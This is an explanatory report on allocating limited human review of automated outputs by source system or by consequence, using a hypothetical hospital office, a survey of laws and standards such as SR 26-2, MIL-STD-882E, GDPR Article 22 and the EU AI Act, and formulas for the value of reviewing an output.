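# Allocating Human Review by Type of System or by Consequence of Action

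## What it means to gate human review by source or by consequence

In human review of automated work, a person checks what a machine has produced or is about to do, and stops or corrects it where it is wrong. Review is one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a given task through monitoring and, when needed, intervention. The subject is older than AI, and researchers have spent decades studying how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

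Software now produces far more than anyone can read, so an organisation that wants human review needs a rule, or gate, for which outputs wait for a person and which pass straight through. The gate can sort outputs by source, meaning the kind of system that made them, or by consequence, meaning what would happen if they were wrong. Many organisations mix the two, often without saying so.

### One office and four sources

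An imaginary hospital's outpatient office uses three automated systems and a human clerk. A rule engine, which applies fixed if-then rules, checks each new prescription against a list of dangerous drug combinations. A statistical model, fitted to old patient records, ranks referrals by urgency. An agent, which uses a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) to take actions through tools, answers patients' emails, moves appointments and issues refunds. The clerk enters insurance details and corrects bills. On an ordinary day the rule engine produces 300 outputs, the model 100, the agent 150 and the clerk 50. One experienced reviewer has time to read 60 of these 600.

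A component-type gate sends an output to human review based on the kind of system that produced it. The hospital might have the reviewer read everything from the agent and nothing from the rule engine. That policy is already inadequate here, because the agent alone produces 150 outputs and the policy provides no way to choose among them.

A consequence gate sends an action to review because of its stakes, irreversibility or novelty, regardless of who or what produced it. The clerk's correction of a very large bill and the agent's largest refund both go to review, while the agent's reminder about tomorrow's appointment goes out without review.

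A combined gate uses both the source and the consequence, in sequence or in a table. In sequence, the hospital could exempt the rule engine's work from review and apply a test of consequence to the rest. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes a table with the influence of a model's output on a decision along one axis and the consequence of that decision along the other. Each cell gives a risk tier, which determines the form of oversight. Influence is a finer measure than the type of system because the same model's influence can vary widely from one decision to another.

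Component-type gates also exist in practice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes an application at the consultancy PwC Singapore in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. People review and approve the AI-generated content before anyone relies on it, whatever the section is about. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports a starker case, in which junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted code changes after a series of outages. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement.

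### Stakes, reversibility and novelty

A consequence gate can use three criteria that are easily confused: stakes, reversibility and novelty. Stakes are the size of the loss if the action is wrong. Reversibility is the share of that loss the organisation can recover if someone finds the error afterwards. Novelty is how much a case differs from those on which anyone has measured the system's error rate. IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for all three: high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible ones such as permanent deletion or payment, and atypical behaviour, for instance a delivery route twice as long as the median. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar list and adds actions that reach outside the organisation and actions in which the system has low confidence.

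In the outpatient office, the criteria can select different actions for review. Suppose the agent issues a $5,000 refund to an insurer with which the hospital settles accounts every month. If the refund is a mistake, the hospital can recover 98% of it at the next settlement, losing $100. The same morning, the agent emails a two-line reminder, naming the clinic, to the wrong person. Say the hospital values that harm at $300. Nobody can unsend the email, so the whole $300 stays lost. Gating by stakes alone would select the refund for review, while gating by the loss that remains after recovery would select the email.

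But recovery depends on someone noticing the error, so reversibility reduces the expected loss only where somebody checks later. If *L* is the stakes, *R* the reversibility and *d* the chance that somebody finds the error in time, the expected loss from a wrong action is *L*(1 − *dR*). With a 50% chance of discovery, the mistaken refund costs the hospital $2,550 on average.

The third item is a request to move an appointment. It looks like thousands the agent has handled, the stakes are low, and the change is easy to undo. But another company's AI assistant wrote it on the patient's behalf, and nobody has tested the agent on requests written by machines, so its novelty is high. Stakes and reversibility describe the loss, whereas novelty means that the known error rate may not apply. Novelty is also relative to the system, since a request can be new to the agent but familiar to the clerk.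 A consequence gate that includes novelty therefore still needs some information about the source.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software security, also distinguishes consequence from reversibility. It ranks reversibility as the most important criterion, "because reversibility converts an error into a cost". Some evidence suggests that users make the same distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, the task that the researchers framed as highest-stakes scored like the low-stakes tasks. Students trusted the agent less and wanted to confirm its actions on a different task, which ended in an externally visible commitment. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the study cannot establish that irreversibility was the cause. It also measures where users want to confirm actions, which may not be where errors do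 the most harm.

### Reviewing a system, reviewing an output

Before the hospital switches the agent on, a committee might review the whole system by running it on 500 old emails and deciding whether the error rate is acceptable. When the reviewer reads one draft email to a patient, they are reviewing a single output. The hospital can't use the committee's result to judge whether the reviewer will spot one bad draft in a pile of 60, or use the reviewer's skill to judge whether it should have bought the agent.

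System-level review continues after launch. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching performance across many cases and eventually retraining the model. They add compliance oversight, such as a hospital officer ordering retraining based on patient reports. Legal duties can also apply at the system level. The EU AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. By contrast, component-type and consequence gates, as this report uses the terms, are rules about single outputs.

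The timing of review is a separate question. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. With approval before execution, the agent pauses until a person approves or rejects the action. With review after execution, the agent acts and a person inspects the result. With escalation triggers, the agent runs by itself until a signal of risk, such as an irreversible operation, halts it and brings in a person.

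Dayos, a business automation company described in IMDA's framework, runs an agent on its own internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are low in severity and fully reversible. The agent resolves these with the user, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer signs off before anything runs. The agent does not act on the last 10%, which includes security changes. All these requests go to the same agent, so a gate based on component type would have treated them alike.

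Approval beforehand is the only kind of review that can prevent an irreversible loss, but it delays every action, including the correct ones. It is also sometimes impossible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time in which a decision must happen with the time a competent person needs to review it, and when the decision window is shorter, nobody can approve each action. Checking afterwards avoids this delay, and a sample may be enough to estimate the error rate, but it can only fix damage that is still reversible.

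### Why sort by source

Source is easy to identify because the hospital's software already logs which system produced each output. Nobody has to judge which outputs need review, and an auditor can confirm compliance by counting the agent's emails and the reviewer's signatures. Source is also a rough proxy for unreliability.

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, makes the argument about systems that answer questions from a company database. A language model that writes the database query will sometimes refer to a column that does not exist or add up the wrong figures, and its false answers have the same format and confident wording as its true ones. If a system is right 85% of the time but gives no sign of which answers are right, the user still has to check them. Wu proposes that a component that can fabricate may shape the question and phrase the reply, but never produce the value. The user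 confirms the question in plain language, and deterministic code (code that always gives the same output for the same input) then fetches the answer. Anyone can reconstruct the query from the confirmed question. Wu applies the same rule to agents, where a component that can fabricate may influence which action the system proposes but never which action it executes. The drawback is narrower coverage, since the system declines any request that the fixed code cannot express.

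Wu's rule is about how to build a system, and a hospital could follow it with little human review. But it supplies the reason for treating the agent and the rule engine differently. That reason has limits, because deterministic code can be wrong every time. If the list of dangerous drug combinations is out of date, the rule engine repeats the same mistake for every patient, with a perfect audit trail. The comparison also leaves out the clerk, who can mistype a number with full confidence. And Wu appeals to consequence to explain why the rule matters more for agents, since someone can contradict a wrong figure later, while an executed action has already happened.

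### Why sort by consequence

The case here is that an hour of review is worth most where an uncaught error would do most damage. The likelihood of error does not settle that by itself. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, give the example of two wrong answers from an AI assistant. One looks highly suspicious, but to fix it the reviewer would have to reconstruct what an ambiguous claim was meant to cover. The other looks only moderately suspicious, and contains a number that the reviewer can correct straight from the cited table. A queue ordered by suspicion puts the first answer on top, though the reviewer may achieve more with the second. Their score for the value of reviewing an item is

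*value = r × c × h / q*

where *r* is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, *c* how readily a reviewer can correct it, *h* its impact and *q* the cost of reviewing it.

In terms of the formula, a gate based on component type is a crude estimate of *r* with everything else held constant, and a gate based on stakes is an estimate of *h* with *r* held constant. Neither estimates the whole product, which is the basic argument for a combined gate. How much the missing factors matter depends on how widely error rates and losses vary in a particular office.

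Gating by consequence requires someone or something to judge the consequence of each action, since log files don't record it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent whose developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling a page never is, so the agent proceeds without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because a click can open a menu or submit a payment, so a language model judges whether the user needs to approve it. For these actions, what the user reviews depends on the judgment of a language model, the kind of component that gating by source would subject to review.

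Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that blocks a list of dangerous actions, automatically approves a list of low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by reversibility and impact, and they call accurate sorting critical. Coarse categories delay safe actions, while fine ones make the classifier a burden to maintain.

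### How reviewers do

Whichever gate the hospital picks, the benefit depends on how often the reviewer sees wrong outputs and how often they stop them. Prevalence is the share of outputs shown to the reviewer that are wrong. The catch rate is the probability that the reviewer stops a wrong output they are shown. If 3 of the day's 60 reviewed outputs are wrong, prevalence is 5%, and if the reviewer stops 2 of the 3, the catch rate that day is two thirds. The gate sets prevalence directly, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also changes the catch rate.

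Much of the evidence comes from medicine, especially from clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians warnings, suggestions or assessments about a patient. The rule engine in the example is one such system. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a US government guide, also includes diagnostic support, data summaries and ready-made sets of medical orders under the term. A clinician overrides an alert by proceeding despite it. An override may be a mistake or a sound judgment that the alert is useless.

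Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of it, instead of checking for oneself. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. For example, a doctor who stops a safe drug after a false warning makes an error of commission, while one who prescribes a dangerous combination because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission.

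Alert fatigue means that people respond less to warnings after receiving many of them. The literature review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found that many publications offer no formal definition of the term. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a person has too much to sort through and too little time to pick out the useful alerts. In desensitization, a person responds less and less to an alert because they have seen it before. Overload would be a reason to send the reviewer fewer useless items, but desensitization would be a problem even in a short queue if the items all looked alike.

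### What different studies could settle

The ideal study would give similar reviewers the same stream of work and the same hours, randomly assign them to a component-type gate or a consequence gate, and add up the losses each gate failed to prevent. Most research makes this comparison only indirectly.

Laboratory experiments can measure the catch rate because the experimenter plants the errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students nine prescribing scenarios, each with one genuine error, and varied whether the software's alerts were correct, incorrect or absent. This design let them trace a missed error to a missing alert. But participants in a simulation are not treating real patients or working the tenth hour of a shift.

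Researchers can use hospital records, which cover real patients and long shifts, to see whether clinicians accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts grows, but usually not whether each response was right. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so they used repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones. Clinicians who receive many alerts may also differ in other ways from those who receive few.

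A clinical trial can randomly assign cases to different review arrangements and track patient outcomes. It can therefore establish whether a particular hospital service can safely send only some cases to human reviewers. The result applies to the machine and threshold tested, and the trial can compare gating by source with gating by consequence only if it has an arm for each.

Experiments on approving agents' actions could come closest to the ideal, since researchers can move the checkpoint without changing the task. They have few older results to build on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight evidence it draws on predates agents that work for long stretches, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to autonomous actions.

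Records from deployed agents show what people approve, reject and undo at work, but they are least informative about outputs that nobody looked at. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) therefore recommends full review of a random fraction of cases, partly because an AI system's errors are correlated across cases and many can be missed at once. Records of reviewed cases are also hard to interpret. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may signal rubber-stamping, but a careful reviewer of a very good agent would also have a low rate. To tell these apart, an organisation can slip known-bad outputs into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers stop, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes.

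## How existing laws and standards decide what a person must check

Legislators, regulators and standards bodies have already written many rules requiring human review. Most contain both a test of the source and a test of the consequence. Usually one test determines whether the rule covers a system, and the other determines how much checking a covered system gets. The order matters because a system that fails the first test is never assessed under the second.

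These laws and standards show how experienced people chose to divide the work of review, after consultation and some bargaining, but they don't show whether allocating it by type of system or by consequence of action catches more errors. Most of them cover the review of whole systems, and only a few cover the single outputs that the hospital's reviewer reads.

### Bank models and the newest systems

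US banks use statistical models to score borrowers, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on supervising these models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. It describes system-level review, in which experts independent enough to object examine a model's design, compare its outputs with later outcomes and monitor its performance in use.

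The test of source comes first. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. Suppose a bank's rule engine declines every applicant whose debts exceed 45% of income. If a manager picked 45% as a convenient number, the rule seems to fall outside the guidance. If an analyst derived it from default statistics, there is a good case that the rule falls inside, even though the code is identical.

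A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered.

The agencies judge the remaining models by consequence, which they call materiality. Materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio affected. Banks judge purpose qualitatively, and a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous oversight. The agencies also consider a model's inherent risk, which grows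 with its complexity and its assumptions, so the assessment still depends partly on the model itself.

An imaginary bank has three systems. The first is a model that estimates the chance of default across $2 billion of consumer loans, so it is highly material. The second predicts how many customers will visit a branch on Friday, which makes it in scope but immaterial. The third is an agent that negotiates repayment plans with borrowers who have fallen behind on the same $2 billion of loans. The agent would rank close to the default model on exposure and purpose, but nobody following SR 26-2 would rank it, because the footnote excludes it from guidance that still covers the branch forecast.

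In the same footnote, the agencies state that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the choice of controls for any tool outside the guidance, so the exclusion does not exempt a tool from control. The exclusion also changes less than it might seem to, because SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poorly managed models. But the bank has no common method to follow for its agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses how much bankers must now work out for themselves, while American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* warns them against waiting.

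The gap may be temporary. The OCC, another of the three agencies that issued the guidance, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, was forthcoming. The request was still planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Under a consequence gate, novelty is a reason for closer review, but SR 26-2 excludes a class of systems because they are novel. That is defensible for a regulator, who may lock in the wrong method by prescribing one too early. But if a bank used the same scope for its own review queue, its experts would review the systems it understood best, and the ones it understood least would be left to whatever other controls it had.

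### Crossing autonomy with severity

An organisation can avoid this kind of gap by using a table to apply both tests to everything. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a US military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, does this for software in weapons, vehicles and other defence equipment. The current edition is an amended version from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

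For hardware, engineers who follow the standard combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. They cannot do this for software, because the probability that a single software function will fail is very hard to determine and cannot be obtained from historical data. Instead of probability, they use the degree of control the software has over the hardware. This is a proxy for how easily a software error becomes an accident, but it gives no information about how often the software errs.

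The standard has five categories of control. Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment when no planned intervention could happen in time to prevent an accident. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or shows an operator information that requires immediate action. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups for each hazard. Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident. Software in the last category has no effect on safety.

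Engineers cross these categories with four levels of severity to get an index, where a lower number means more work:

| Software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further safety analysis or testing.

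Software that closes a cargo door by itself, too fast for anyone to stop it, is autonomous. If the worst plausible accident is an injury that keeps someone off work for a few days, the severity is marginal and the index is 3. Software that advises an operator on storing ammunition is influential if other safeguards prevent an accident whether or not the operator follows the advice. The worst accident would kill people, so the severity is catastrophic, and the index is again 3. Engineers must therefore give both programs the same analysis and testing. The door software would rank far above the ammunition software if only autonomy counted, and below it if only severity did.

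How much the software's level of control affects the index depends on severity. When severity is negligible, the index is 4 whether the software is autonomous or influential. When severity is catastrophic, reducing the software's control from autonomous to influential moves the index only from 1 to 3. Influential software that could contribute to deaths is therefore still rated as more critical than autonomous software whose failures would have negligible consequences.

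The standard also covers skipped or unfinished tasks. If a program doesn't complete the tasks for index 1, its staff must record the software's contribution as a high risk, and the program manager must decide whether to pay for the tasks or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. At index 3, the risk is recorded as medium. A hospital with 600 outputs and time to read 60 could similarly have a named manager accept the risk of leaving the other 540 unread.

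The table is of limited use to a designer of review queues because it sets how much effort engineers spend on a program before and during its use, not which individual outputs a person should read. It also requires less effort for software when something else can intervene, which in some systems is a human operator. In those systems, the table depends on how often the operator catches errors but does not measure it. The table also has no axis for novelty, although its categories have spread to other settings. The FAA's *AC 450.141-1* (2020), a circular from the US aviation regulator, reprints them.

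The standard grades a system by its role, not strictly by its component type, so a language model and a rule engine with the same authority over the same door would share a row. This role is close to the idea of influence on a decision, which European law has also had to deal with.

### Decisions that no person took

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The right applies only if a decision meets both a test of source and a test of consequence. The test of source is coarse, because it separates machines from people but treats all machines alike.

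As an exception to this right, an organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result, so human review starts with a complaint. This takes little reviewer time and directs attention to people who believe they have suffered a loss, but it misses errors that the affected person cannot see and rarely catches mistakes in their favour.

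The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely". Suppose the hospital's statistical model puts a patient near the bottom of the referral list, and each morning the clerk approves all 100 rankings in two minutes. The hospital might argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person took part. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Under that reading, the machine's influence on the outcome matters more than who formally signs. Even so, a competent reviewer with full authority may agree with the machine every time,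 and the legal test cannot establish whether this is because the model is excellent or because the reviewer is inattentive.

Article 22 still applies in its existing form in December 2026. The European Commission proposed changing it as part of a wider simplification of data law, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop these changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own, and EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, noted that the existing rules remain in force until the institutions agree on a final text.

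### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the first question is broader. *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission's checklist for companies, starts with whether a system is an AI system at all, since not every automated decision-making system is one. It then covers the purpose that the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) intends it to serve.

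The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system's purpose can make it high-risk. The system may be a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or be such a product itself. Or it may serve a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Purpose is a proxy for consequence that regulators can check in advance. But the classification applies to a whole system, so the rules cover a harmless output from a hiring tool but not a disastrous action by a system with an unlisted purpose. In the outpatient office, the agent's $5,000 refund would not make the agent high-risk.

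Under the Act, a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act gives four cases: narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already completed, checks for deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, and preparatory tasks. If the hospital hires nurses, a program that puts every CV into the same format might be exempt, but one that ranks the candidates would not. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Providers assess this themselves, but they must document the assessment and register the system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), published for comment in May, describe the resulting category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk.

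The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. These factors are roughly the axes of the military table plus one more, but the article does not combine them into an index or table, and for most systems it does not specify which outputs a person should read.

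The exception concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Legislators chose this type of system because of its stakes, but the rule itself depends only on the type of system, since every match needs two reviewers whatever the planned action. The requirement may not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are arguably the settings where a false match does the person most harm.

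A system can comply with Article 14 even if its human oversight doesn't work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers are effective. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it at the right time.

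None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules that apply in December 2026 include bans on certain practices, a duty to support staff in learning about AI, and transparency rules. Two further bans, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, began on 2 December. None of these rules requires a person to review an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them.

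The amendments also moved the boundary of the high-risk category. An AI system used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The legislators sorted systems by purpose, then added a test of consequence to catch the dangerous ones that the purpose test would exclude. SR 26-2 lacks this kind of additional test for agents.

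A new annex sorts AI technologies into coded groups, including expert systems, machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agentic AI. Outside bodies that assess high-risk systems must use these codes to specify which technologies they want authorisation to examine. The type of system therefore helps determine who is competent to review it, even where it does not determine whether review is required. The same approach would suit the hospital, because the person best able to spot a bad drug rule may be a poor judge of the agent's emails.

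US federal agencies apply a comparable test to their own use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025), the Office of Management and Budget defined AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to such uses, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. "Principal basis" covers more decisions than the GDPR's "solely", because an output can be the main reason for a decision that an official signs. The hospital's referral model would still meet this test if the clerk approved its list. The test might not cover a summary that leaves out one crucial fact, if the official can point to several other grounds for the decision.

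### Software that a clinician can check

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA does not regulate a program as a device if it meets four criteria. The program must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

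The ban on images and signals is a test of source, based on the kind of input. The last criterion also concerns the source, but unusually, it depends on whether a person can check the software's reasoning. The earlier rules call for more human review when risk is higher, whereas this one reduces regulation because human review is possible. According to a 2026 summary in the National Law Review, software that offers options and makes its reasoning clear is likely to stay outside regulation, while software that issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic will probably face oversight.

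Whether a use is time-critical depends on the situation as well as the software. A doctor with ten seconds to act cannot review the basis for a recommendation, however well the screen explains it. But a decision can have high stakes without being urgent. A program that helps an oncologist choose a toxic drug over several days could meet all four criteria, even though a mistake might be fatal. For such cases, the statute lets the FDA bring software back under regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

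The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January, according to Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* (2026). The changes were modest. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA is now more willing to accept software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the criterion on independent review, and now discusses urgency under both that criterion and the one on supporting a professional's decision. In Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), lawyers objected that the FDA still cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias.

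That objection is about how well the FDA documented its reasoning, and the concern may be valid even if the citation is thin. The more important problem is that people who can review a recommendation may not do so. If the hospital's rule engine shows which two drugs interact and why, it has a good claim to stay outside device regulation because doctors can review its reasoning, even if some close the warning without reading it.

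### Approval checkpoints for agents

Guidance written for agents comes closest to requiring human approval of individual actions. The 2026 framework from Singapore's regulator, IMDA, applies only to agents and recommends approval checkpoints based on stakes, irreversibility and atypical behaviour. SR 26-2 also sorts by type of system, but it excludes agents, whatever the consequences of their actions. Because the Singapore framework covers only agents, its checkpoints would not apply to the clerk's correction of a very large bill or to a rule engine that cancelled a thousand prescriptions.

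Companies that sell tools for building agents give similar advice. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers to sort agents' actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but an operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. AWS cites the randomness of language models as one reason for requiring approval, which is an argument based on the type of system, but it sorts the actions by consequence.

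The "or" in the last tier can send too many outputs to review. Suppose 100 of the hospital agent's 150 daily outputs are emails. Nobody can unsend an email, so if the tier is read literally, all 100 must go to a reviewer who has time for only 60 outputs in total. Most of these emails are routine reminders, and an error in one would usually do little harm. To be workable, the tier needs a minimum loss below which an irreversible action can go ahead without review, and the hospital has to set that figure itself.

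AWS also recommends automatically filtering out actions that breach company policy before a person sees the queue, which should leave the reviewer with mainly ambiguous cases. This saves time, but it also removes the errors that are easiest to recognise, so the reviewer could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than tests on an unfiltered queue would suggest.

If no reviewer responds in time, AWS advises passing the request to someone else or falling back to a safe default. The safe default for a payment is usually to do nothing, but doing nothing may be the more harmful choice when a patient has asked to bring an urgent appointment forward. Choosing the default therefore also requires judging the consequences.

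The table sets out the order of the tests in each text and the cases that can escape them.

| Text | First test | Second test | What falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | Source: a statistical, economic or financial model, excluding generative and agentic AI | Consequence: materiality, from exposure and purpose | High-stakes agents and simple rule engines, left to the bank's other controls |
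| MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense) | Source: the software's degree of control | Consequence: severity, crossed with control in a table | Novel cases, and errors that a human operator was supposed to catch |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Source: a decision based solely on automated processing | Consequence: legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Significant decisions that a person approves without following the machine blindly enough to trigger the right, and harms to organisations |
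| EU AI Act | Source: an AI system | Consequence, by proxy: a high-risk purpose, with exceptions for low influence | Harmful actions by systems with unlisted purposes, and all high-risk systems until the postponed rules apply |
| US federal high-impact test | Source: AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action | Consequence: significant effects on rights or safety | Outputs that shape a decision without being a principal basis for it |
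| Clinical decision support guidance (FDA) | Source: the kind of input, and whether a clinician can review the reasoning | Situation: whether the clinician has time to review it | High-stakes recommendations that a clinician could check but does not |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Source: an agent | Consequence: stakes, irreversibility and atypical behaviour | Consequential actions by people and by other software |
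| Approval tiers (AWS) | Source: an agent | Consequence: impact and reversibility | Novel actions that look low-risk and reversible |

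## The arithmetic of spending limited review time

The hospital's reviewer can read only a tenth of the day's outputs, so the hospital needs to estimate the benefit of reviewing each one. A short formula gives that estimate and can be used to work out when sorting by source works better than sorting by consequence.

### What one review is worth

Suppose the reviewer reads an output before it takes effect. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *r* the share of that loss that the hospital can expect to recover later without the review. If nobody reads the output, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). Review averts a fraction *d* of that loss, where *d* is the catch rate. The review also has a cost *c*, which is mostly the reviewer's time. Its value is therefore

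*value = p × d × L × (1 − r) − c*

*L* is the amount at stake, and *r* measures reversibility as the recoverable share multiplied by the chance of discovery. For the agent's mistaken $5,000 refund, *r* is 49%. If 3% of the agent's outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of errors and a review costs $2, reviewing such a refund is worth about $59 after subtracting the cost of the review. If staff always found such mistakes at the next settlement, *r* would be 98% and the review would be worth 40 cents. Reviewing the agent's email, with an unrecoverable $300 at stake, is worth about $5.

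Knowing which system produced an email helps the hospital estimate *p*. The hospital doesn't know whether a particular email is wrong, but it may know that 3% of the agent's outputs and 0.5% of the rule engine's were wrong at the last count. These averages are coarse, since the same agent may be nearly perfect at reminders and poor at refunds.

When a kind of request is new, the hospital is uncertain about *p*. Suppose the agent's error rate on requests written by other companies' AI assistants is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. For a single request, only the average, 8%, matters, because the formula is linear in *p*. But each review also helps the hospital learn which rate is right. Fifty such requests would contain either about one error or about seven, and knowing which would tell the hospital how to treat every later request of this kind. The formula omits that benefit, so it undervalues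 reviewing novel cases.

It also omits the harm a reviewer does by stopping a correct output. When 3% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 of them and catches 80% of the errors stops 2.4 wrong outputs on average. If the same reviewer wrongly stops 2% of the correct ones, that adds almost two needless interventions. Each may do little harm, but they are a drawback of any gate that sends many harmless outputs to review.

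### Ranking by value per minute

If the hospital has already paid for a fixed number of review hours, it no longer has to ask whether each review is worth its cost. It has to decide which outputs get the time. The best rule, which is close to Park and colleagues' score but adds reversibility, is to rank outputs by the expected loss averted per minute,

*p × d × L × (1 − r) / t*

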